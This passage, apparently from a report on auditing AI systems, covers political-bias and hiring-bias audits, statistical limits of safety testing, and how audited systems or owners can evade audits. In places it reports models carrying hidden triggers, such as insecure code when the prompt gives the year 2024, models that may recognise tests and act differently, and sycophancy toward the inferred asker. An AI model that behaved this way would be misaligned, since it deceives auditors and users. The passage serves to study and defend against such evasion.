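The other two kinds are hypothesis validity and consequential validity. Hypothesis validity is whether the results confirm what is already known. An auditor could test it by instructing a chatbot to argue for one party and checking that its bias score rises. Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring. An auditor could check whether a developer that trains its chatbot to score well also makes it less willing to discuss politics.

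*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) shows how a repeatable result can mislead. The researchers gave six leading models three political questionnaires, and all six leaned left on all three, which looks like good evidence of reliability and convergent validity. But the answers changed with the asker's stated politics. On 500 strongly partisan survey questions, the share of answers closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, depending on the model, when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. It rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. In a follow-up on 30 questions without any such claim, the models said 75% of the time that the asker wanted the answer Democrats prefer.

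Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the questionnaires partly measure how a model adapts to the person it assumes is asking. The three tests agreed partly because they shared this weakness. They point out that the models do lean left under the usual prompt. A model's account of what an asker wants is also weak evidence of what caused its answer, and a model might treat the added sentence as a cue to answer in character. Whatever the cause, the score under the usual prompt poorly predicted what these models told someone who claimed to be a conservative.

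Tests designed for people may need fresh checks before they are used on language models, because a test's record with people does not establish how stable it is with a model. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that rephrasing the prompt shifted models' scores, and they write that people don't change their answers in this way. This overstates people's consistency, since their survey answers are known to vary with the wording and the interviewer.

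### How often researchers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and a language model then screened out the clearly unsuitable ones. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445.

Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, the questions came entirely from easily available data, which can subtly distort results. For example, a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator uses numbers that make the arithmetic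 easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

The review leaves out many benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Its percentages are also approximate, because assigning papers to categories required judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The results of Desai and colleagues suggest that the missing checks matter, especially for safety. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. The scoring method also had a strong influence, as benchmarks graded by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks for the same concept did. When benchmarks correlate weakly, a company's good result on one bias test is weak evidence of how it would do on another. This doesn't prove that either benchmark is bad, since a concept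 such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

### What the other disciplines add

Even a valid test of a chatbot's answers doesn't establish whose conversations the test represents or how many people the answers affect. Other disciplines have tools for such questions.

| Discipline | Question | Tool | Use in an audit of a chatbot's politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychometrics | Is the score due to the model or to the choice of questions? | Item difficulty | Compare models that answered different questions |
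| Survey sampling | Whom or what do the data represent? | Random sample from a stated population | Draw prompts from real conversations |
| Causal inference | What would have happened otherwise? | Controlled comparison | Change only the asker's stated party |
| Epidemiology | How many people meet the behaviour, and how many does it harm? | Incidence | Count newly misled users per month |
| Economics | How do people and companies respond? | Elasticity | Estimate how many users switch to a rival |
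| Animal behaviour | Why does the behaviour exist? | Four questions about its causes and history | Trace a lean to its trigger, its training or its usefulness |

Psychometrics is the science of mental testing. In its simplest model of a test, the chance of a correct answer depends on the ability θ of whoever takes the test and the difficulty b of the question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model with an ability of 1 gets a question of difficulty 0 right 73% of the time and a question of difficulty 2 right 27% of the time. Two models with the same percentage score on different questions may therefore differ greatly in ability. In an opinion survey, "difficulty" means how reluctant respondents are to agree with a statement.

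Desai and colleagues used this formula to check whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, first with one ability per model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. They did this for a pair of tests that both measure whether models refuse harmful requests, and for a pair in which one test instead measures whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. Using separate abilities improved the predictions about three times as much for the second pair. This is expected because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests and fails on harmless ones.

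Survey researchers first define the population they want to measure. For a chatbot, this could be all its ordinary conversations or only hostile attempts to provoke it, and the results may differ sharply. OpenAI found moderate bias in response to emotionally charged prompts, but estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed any sign of bias. Sampling can also reduce the influence of whoever writes the test. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) replaces the 20 to 65 statements of a typical voting-advice tool with every motion put to a vote in a chosen period, thousands in all, from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. These motions represent what parliaments vote on, which may differ greatly from what people ask a chatbot. Transcripts from an older chatbot are an imperfect substitute for conversations with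 one that is not yet in use, because what users type next depends on the reply they just received.

In causal inference, an effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe both for the same person. An auditor can come much closer with a chatbot by opening a new conversation and asking the same question with one sentence changed. Törnberg and Schimmel did this and found a large shift when the asker was identified as conservative. They also tried a sentence that introduced the asker as an academic researcher, which changed no model's result by more than 5 percentage points, so the large shift came from the conservative identity and not from adding a sentence. A comparison of real conversations couldn't have shown this, because conservative and liberal users ask about different things. Measuring effects on the users themselves requires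 randomised experiments or careful comparisons between groups.

Epidemiologists pay close attention to exposure and to the denominator of a rate. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day, 1% of them are about politics, and 0.01% of all its answers are politically biased. That is 100,000 biased answers a day, or one in every hundred political answers. OpenAI reported its figure as a share of all responses, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, which makes it look smaller than a share of political responses would. The figure also counts responses, not people. Incidence is the number of new cases among the people at risk over a period. If 50 of 10,000 undecided voters who used the chatbot in a month came to believe a false claim about a candidate, the incidence would be 5 per 1,000 per month. The auditor would then need to compare this with the rate among similar voters who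 hadn't used it.

Economists study how people and companies adjust to change. Users who dislike a chatbot's politics can switch to a rival, and elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to a change in price or quality. Switching helps only if the rivals differ. On the Swiss questionnaire, Barmettler found 92.3% agreement among the leading models of 19 families, compared with 88.6% among politicians from the same party. Companies also adjust. Bean and colleagues warn that developers trying to improve on a popular benchmark gradually fit their methods to it, which makes its scores less informative. If applicants learn that a résumé screener rewards a certain phrase, they will start using it, and earlier audits will no longer describe the screener's effects.

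### Studying machines as biologists study animals

In *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), twenty-three researchers from computer science, economics, biology and other fields proposed a science of how machines behave. They compare it to ethology, which studies animal behaviour by considering an animal's physiology together with its environment and evolutionary history. The paper treats intelligent machines as "a class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology". It takes up four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animals, which apply readily to a chatbot whose answers lean left politically.

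- **Function:** What does the behaviour achieve that helps it persist? Agreeing with users may please them and the people who rate answers during training.
- **Mechanism:** What produces it now? This includes both outside triggers, such as the asker's stated party, and the model's internal computations.
- **Development:** How did this model acquire it? Barmettler cites evidence that models start near the political centre and move left when developers train them to follow instructions.
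- **Evolution:** How did it spread from one generation of systems to the next? Developers reuse data, code and methods, so a habit can pass from one company's models to another's.

A behavioural audit can find the triggers, but it can't by itself reveal the computations. To study how behaviour developed, an auditor needs earlier versions of the model or records of its training, which requires at least outside-the-box access. So although the comparison with animals supports a separate science of behaviour, it doesn't support judging systems by behaviour alone. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a later and similar proposal, describes its approach as a complement to the analysis of models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers the field in a chapter on studying models' behaviour, including their strategic thinking and moral reasoning.

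### When the measures are themselves contested

Social scientists still argue about how to define and measure intelligence or ideology, and auditors who borrow their methods take on some of these disputes. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) goes further and argues that instruments help to create what they measure. She thinks evaluations should show the range of values that appear in a model's answers instead of reducing them to a single verdict.

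An auditor who doesn't define a concept such as bias still relies on some definition of it, but nobody else can examine that definition. With an explicit definition, people who disagree about what bias is can still agree that Llama 4 was less even-handed than GPT-5 in Anthropic's sense. They can also check whether a conclusion holds under several definitions. Wallach and colleagues include disagreement over a concept among the things to examine, and they warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for humans.

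A company that is free to choose a definition can also pick one that suits its product. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the definition by which they judged their own models, and Anthropic also trains its models to be even-handed. It would be safer for someone else to set the definition before testing starts. Researchers can't settle whether a chatbot ought to help equally with a well-supported view and a poorly supported one by measuring better. Someone with the authority to choose has to do so, much as US regulators did when they adopted the four-fifths rule for hiring. Statisticians still criticise that rule, but it gives employers and auditors a common standard.

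## What can be inferred from questions and answers alone

Even with an agreed definition and a valid test, an auditor with black-box access has only a list of questions and answers. How much the auditor can prove from it depends mostly on how they chose the questions and whether the system's owner influenced the answers.

### When no test fails

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 questions at random from those that users ask a chatbot, and none of the answers is dangerous. The chatbot may still fail sometimes. If its failure rate is p, each question has a 1 − p chance of a safe answer, and the chance that all n answers are safe is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the auditor rules out any failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

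p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a chatbot passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the chatbot ten million times a day, that result is compatible with up to 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of ordinary use.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, which would also depend on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. Accepting a higher bound or less confidence reduces the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with control programs trained by trial and error, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below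 5%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the 3/n rule in 1983. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that gives no harmful answers to them may still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a system with a given failure rate passes every test. The largest of the eight test sets in the review had 2,100 items.

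| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur also argues that clean results have some value. Suppose a developer says that an update has halved a model's failure rate. If the old rate was 1%, 520 clean answers multiply the odds that the rate halved, rather than stayed the same, by about 14. If the old rate was 0.1%, they multiply those odds by only 1.3. Existing tests can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

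The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Test writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation will probably handle the next. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 questions then count as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.3%.

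### Conditions that tests rarely meet

Some faults appear only under a particular condition, such as a date or a phrase. If a share p of the test questions meet the condition, the chance that at least one of n questions does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a condition that occurs once in a million questions, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it. The other 99% of the time, the tests miss the fault, even if the system fails whenever the condition occurs. If the system is used ten million times a day, the condition would occur about ten times a day. An auditor would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

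An auditor who guesses the trigger needs only one test. The model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 would have failed as soon as someone tried that year. But guessing quickly becomes impractical as triggers get longer. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^16 four-word phrases, and trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take over 300,000 years.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) concerns systems with a trigger that is rare in testing but common in use. It proves that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk of such systems if the expected number of tests containing the trigger stays below some fixed limit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted faults also can't feasibly be found by sending queries, and for some models reading the weights doesn't help either. These results describe worst cases,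 and experiments are needed to measure how often auditors find planted faults in practice.

### Inputs nobody tried

So far we have assumed that the test questions are a random sample of the questions people will ask later. Without that assumption, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on how often the system will fail in use. Suppose a chatbot answers every English question correctly and every Welsh question wrongly. A test in English would find no failures, but if a council used the chatbot to answer residents who write in Welsh, every answer would be wrong.

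Yan and Zhang (2022) prove in *Active Fairness Auditing* that cleverer questioning doesn't remove this problem. If two systems give the same answers to everything an auditor asks but differ elsewhere, an auditor who follows a fixed procedure will reach the same conclusion about both, even if the procedure chooses each question based on earlier answers. Both systems get the same first question and give the same answer, which leads to the same second question, and so on.

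Any conclusion about untested inputs needs an assumption about what those inputs will be like, or about how much the system's answers can change between similar inputs. The answers alone can't justify that assumption. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who has often used an AI tool to summarise short documents, with good results. She then uses it for a different task, drafting arguments from a large set of long documents.

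An auditor can at least check how closely the test questions resemble real ones. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and only 0.057 to the real questions. This difference is a good reason not to apply the test results to ordinary use. It matters less for claims about deliberate attacks, which the tests are meant to imitate, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the tests with.

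Failures are easier to interpret than clean results because later results cannot cancel them. If a chatbot has once given a stranger someone's home address, it is able to do so, however it responds to other users. The failures an auditor has found therefore set a lower bound on how many exist and how bad the worst one is. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, point out that an auditor can prove misconduct by witnessing it, but would have to try every possible input to prove its absence.

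The lower bound holds only if the failures are real, so the auditor should reproduce them and check the grading. It is a bound on the number of failures, not their rate. If 20 of 100 hostile prompts succeed, the auditor has found 20 failures but doesn't know whether ordinary users will see a failure once in ten conversations or once in ten million. A random sample can also put a lower bound on the failure rate in the population it came from. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led its Claude 2 model to give a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for prompts of that kind. However, Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to a user.

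### Choosing the questions well

A skilled attacker can learn much more per attempt than random sampling would. Kaur measures this by comparing how often an attack succeeds against unsafe systems and against safe ones. Suppose a team of attackers would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If one full campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from a fixed list might take about 4,400 prompts, if the question is whether the failure rate is 0.1% or half that. But a team that also breaks 90% of safe systems learns nothing from a failure, so a high success rate alone doesn't make a good test. Kaur recommends trying the attack on a model known to be unsafe, which few laboratories report doing. The hundred or so prompts in a campaign count as one trial, because the attackers base each prompt on the answers to earlier ones.

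Yan and Zhang study the same issue for fairness. Their auditor estimates the gap between two groups' pass rates to within a margin ε. With random sampling, the number of queries needed grows as 1/ε². For the résumé screener, the usual formula gives about 770 files from each group for a margin of 5 percentage points, and about 19,200 for a margin of 1 point.

An auditor who knows what type of model the company uses can sometimes manage with far fewer queries. Suppose the screener multiplies each of d features, such as years of experience, by a weight, adds up the results and passes everyone above a threshold. The auditor can submit invented files that differ only in years of experience, halving the range each time to find where a rejection turns into a pass. By doing this for each feature, the auditor learns enough about the weights to calculate the pass rates. Yan and Zhang prove that, if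 the features follow a bell curve in each group, the number of queries needed is about d or 1/ε², whichever is smaller, apart from logarithmic factors. By the formula for their procedure, auditing a screener with 30 features to within the 1-point margin would need fewer than 2,000 queries, instead of over 38,000.

Yan and Zhang prove that when a type of model is flexible enough to produce many different patterns of answers, there are always cases in which this advantage disappears, because no method does much better than random sampling. They also describe the best possible fixed procedure for any type of model, but show that even estimating how many queries it needs is computationally intractable. Their practical program handles only two groups at a time. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) extends the approach to more than two groups, such as the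 four combinations of status and sex in a German credit data set.

### Owners who want to pass

A company can answer every question honestly and replace the model after the audit. If the auditor can repeat its questions, the new model must give the same answers to them, but it can treat everyone else differently. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if no such replacement could make its estimate wrong by more than the allowed margin. Meeting this standard can take far more queries than estimating accurately. In one of their examples, a model rejects everyone in one group and could accept any combination of the n members of the other. A fixed number of random queries is enough to estimate the gap in acceptance rates to within 25 percentage points, however large n is. Guarding against a replacement takes a number of queries that grows in proportion to n.

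Godinot and colleagues prove that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no choice of questions gives better protection than a random one. The gap between men's and women's pass rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Checking 10% of each group still leaves a range of 1.8 open to a later model. In their experiments, simple models left much less room for manipulation on the larger data sets, while some models built from decision trees came close to the theoretical worst case.

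*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much a company could widen the gap between two groups' selection rates after passing an audit. The company could widen it by at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if reversed, B is the number the auditor checks and s is the size of the larger group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the screener selects 300 men and 210 women. Selecting any of the 700 rejected men or rejecting any of the 210 selected women would widen the gap, so N is 910. Even if the auditor checks the 400 most useful files, a new model could widen the gap by 51 percentage points, from 9 to 60.

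No employer is likely to go that far, because it also wants competent staff. When Verma and colleagues tried the manipulation with ordinary types of model, the increase stayed below the theoretical figure. A simple defence is to take a new random sample of a few dozen files from each group, without warning, after the audit. This would easily reveal a 60-point gap.

False answers during the audit are harder to deal with. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company needs only a few of them to hide unfairness. With 200 men and 200 women in the audit, each changed answer moves one group's pass rate by half a percentage point, so a company can hide one point of unfairness by changing two answers. The auditor can include control questions whose true answers are already known. But with five controls, and an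 80% chance that the company fails to recognise each one, the chance of catching those two changes is only about 2%.

Their remedy has the company first commit to answers for, say, 2,000 files. A cryptographic method then lets the auditor read 400 of them without revealing which to the company. By their formula, the company would have to change about 220 answers to be sure of a 95% chance of passing, and five controls would then catch it about 37% of the time. This probably overstates the protection, because the formula gives a number of changes that is sufficient, and fewer might be enough. In their tests on three data sets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but it did little for a hate-speech data set in which the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases.

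Auditors can also compare a company's answers with their own reference data, such as posts that a fair moderation system should allow. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works only if the data stay private. A company that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look fair and plausible.

### Whether the tested system is the one in use

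Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. More laboratory tests would only have given a more precise estimate of how the cars behaved in laboratories. Measuring emissions on the road, in normal use, showed that the cars polluted more there and exposed the deception without anyone reading the software.

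Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, use the diesel scandal to argue that AI auditors should stop assuming that the answers they receive are truthful. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, write instead that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the AI would behave in practice, whereas human recruiters can behave differently when they know someone is watching. That guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the same system as customers do, and neither the system nor its owner treats the auditor's queries differently. A company that provides a special interface for auditors can break the first condition, and a language model that recognises tests can break the second without its owner's help.

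Owners can also clean up whatever an auditor is about to look at. Godinot and colleagues (2026) cite a Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library, which Japanese regulators were searching for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators' searches then gave too favourable a picture of what Meta's users in Japan were seeing.

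An auditor can compare a company's answers with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see on their screens. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that without such a source, an auditor can't detect a company that adjusts its answers just enough to pass. Some answers will differ even if the company is honest, for instance because the auditor has to guess users' gender from their names. The auditor therefore estimates how many mismatches such errors would cause and checks whether there are more. In a simulation with data on adults' incomes, names gave the right gender 94.2% of the time. The audit used 127 of its 750 queries for these cross-checks and detected manipulation 70% of the time.

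The company must not help estimate the honest mismatch rate, because it could set the rate high enough to hide its own changes.

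## Experiments with matched, invented cases

An auditor who compares a company's real applicants has to allow for differences in their education and experience, even if the company answers every query honestly. A correspondence audit avoids this problem, because the auditor invents the applicants and changes only one thing, such as the name. Researchers running such audits on language models have found bias in both directions, and sometimes none.

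### From employers to language models

Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to their invented résumés at random, so only chance could give one group of names better résumés. The researchers counted the calls from employers, who reached a voicemail greeting recorded by someone of the race and sex that the name suggested, according to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* reports that applicants with white names got 50% more callbacks overall and gained more from a better résumé than those with Black names.

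In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment with more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points on average, but this gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The average gap between men and women was not statistically significant, but its standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, which an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed.

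The method is easier to use on language models than on employers. An employer who receives two identical résumés will notice, but an auditor can show a model each version in a separate conversation. Testing a model is also cheap. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of 1,080 decisions by one commercial model at about $2.20.

### Fourteen models, one question

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) followed the design of Kline and colleagues as closely as they could. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name.

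The researchers prompted the model to act as a hiring manager. They gave it the firm, job title, location and date of the advertisement, followed by one candidate's profile, and asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen. The model had to answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

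If the names made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test checks this, with b and c standing for the two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Treating the white-named and Black-named candidates as two unrelated groups would increase the margin of error from about 0.3 points to 0.5, and the auditor would need nearly three times as many résumés to bring it back down. Because four pairs shared each advertisement, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

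The table gives the results for all 14 models. A plus sign means that the model favoured white or male names, and a minus sign means that it favoured Black or female names.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers | Race gap in points (95% interval) | Pairs: only white / only Black accepted | Gender gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | 953 / 443 | +1.92 |
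| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | 871 / 904 | +0.11 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | 1,382 / 1,421 | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | 428 / 467 | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | 1,099 / 1,183 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | 926 / 1,016 | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | 786 / 881 | no result |
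| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | 381 / 527 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 193 / 354 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | 404 / 571 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | 985 / 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | 543 / 792 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 511 / 895 | −0.67 |
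| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 1,460 / 2,183 | −0.84 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names by the usual 5% standard. Running 14 tests at that standard creates a good chance of at least one false alarm, so Gao and colleagues also applied a stricter threshold of 5% divided by 14. Seven models still significantly favoured Black names, but Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast no longer did. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured men, and ten of the other twelve favoured women.

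Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them back towards it. Their data support the first shift better than the second, because GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The first shift is also uncertain, since the evidence for it comes from a single model from 2023, and the study included none of the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Testing models' answers also can't show that training caused the changes.

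GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is almost the same size as the 2.1 percentage points for human employers, but the two are hard to compare. Because the model accepted 91% of candidates, a Black name made acceptance only about 2% less likely, whereas it made a callback a third less likely in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. But the model rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones, so it looks worse when measured by rejections.

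### What an audit can detect

How an auditor asks the question might also change the answer. An earlier test on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

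Researchers gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 12 profiles in each of three fields under 40 different names. The models rated an applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants. They planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering the fields, the three formats, and Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants. None showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests. Switching from rating to ranking made no detectable difference to any group in any field.

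The yes-or-no hiring test is closest to what Gao and colleagues did. It found a gap of 0.2 points between Black and white names, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the test could detect a gap of about 0.5 points. Only Qwen3.5-397B was in both studies, so the results don't contradict each other. Hiring ratings slightly favoured Black applicants, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after the correction.

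The order of the applicants had a clearer effect. Being listed first in a ranking gave an applicant an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. The estimates are too uncertain to show which is larger, but an auditor who always listed the white applicant first could easily mistake an effect of position for an effect of race. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the order to prevent this.

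They also varied the quality of the applicants. When four identical applications appeared side by side under names associated with different races, the models ranked them equal every time. The models did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. These ties are uninformative because the prompt allowed them and there was nothing else to base a ranking on.

When the researchers reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. But the schedule for this part of the study had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

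A finding of no bias may mean that the models are fair or that the test is too weak. One way to tell is to plant a disparity of known size in the data and check whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings and recovered planted gaps of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19. Their estimates for gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 were 0.08 and 0.03, with margins of error that included zero. The analysis can therefore find large gaps reliably, but not gaps as small as the one in the charity study, where Asian applicants ranked 0.067 positions lower.

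Planting a disparity to see whether the analysis recovers it tests only the later steps of an audit. If a model doesn't associate the name Jamal with Black people, an audit that uses the name to signal race will miss any bias the model has against them, however well the analysis recovers the planted disparity.

An equivalence test gives more direct evidence that an effect is small. It checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set beforehand. After collecting more hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran ruled out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions, which is below the 0.067 in the charity study. They could not rule out a penalty of 0.067 in the lending and triage rankings.

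Auditors also need to know how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove this noise. Morla and colleagues sent a model the same request three times at that setting and got two different decisions. They also describe a mistake in their first draft. For each profile, they had compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six groups of names with the gap between two runs of the same prompt. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which looked like substantial bias.

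But six random numbers usually spread further apart than two. For scores that follow a bell curve, the average spread of six is 2.25 times the average difference between two, and this mismatch produced nearly all the apparent bias. The observed spread should be compared with the spread that noise would produce across six runs. With that correction, the number of results above the noise level fell from 32 of 40 to 10, and most of those 10 came from cases where the model hardly varied, which makes the ratio unreliable.

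A separate test checked whether the same groups consistently scored higher. It found a consistent order in 4 of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, but the highest and lowest groups were less than 3 points apart on a 100-point scale.

### Differences that cancel out

An average gap near zero can hide many individual differences. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-oss-120b had a race gap of only 0.16 points, yet it treated the two candidates differently in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo did. Those differences went almost equally in both directions, so they nearly cancelled out in the average. Some may have been reactions to particular names and others random noise. Gao and colleagues did not measure the noise because they assumed that answers at temperature zero would not vary.

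For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés. They ran each résumé twice under each of eight names, for men and women of four racial groups. The models had to state facts in the first three sentences of each summary and, in the fourth, judge how well the applicant suited the job.

On average, the tone hardly changed with the name. In the three open models, however, large changes in the wording of the fourth sentence were more common when the name changed than when the same name was run twice. For example, a Llama model credited an applicant for chief executive with "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's and with "staff management" when it was a Black man's.

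Two of the four models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, then acted as judges and scored the applicants from 1 to 10. Suppose the pass mark is 6 and three of an applicant's eight versions reach it. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight names, and 15 of those pairs get different decisions. Averaged over all applicants, this flip rate was as follows for summaries written by Gemma:

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
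|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the fourth sentence of the summary | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

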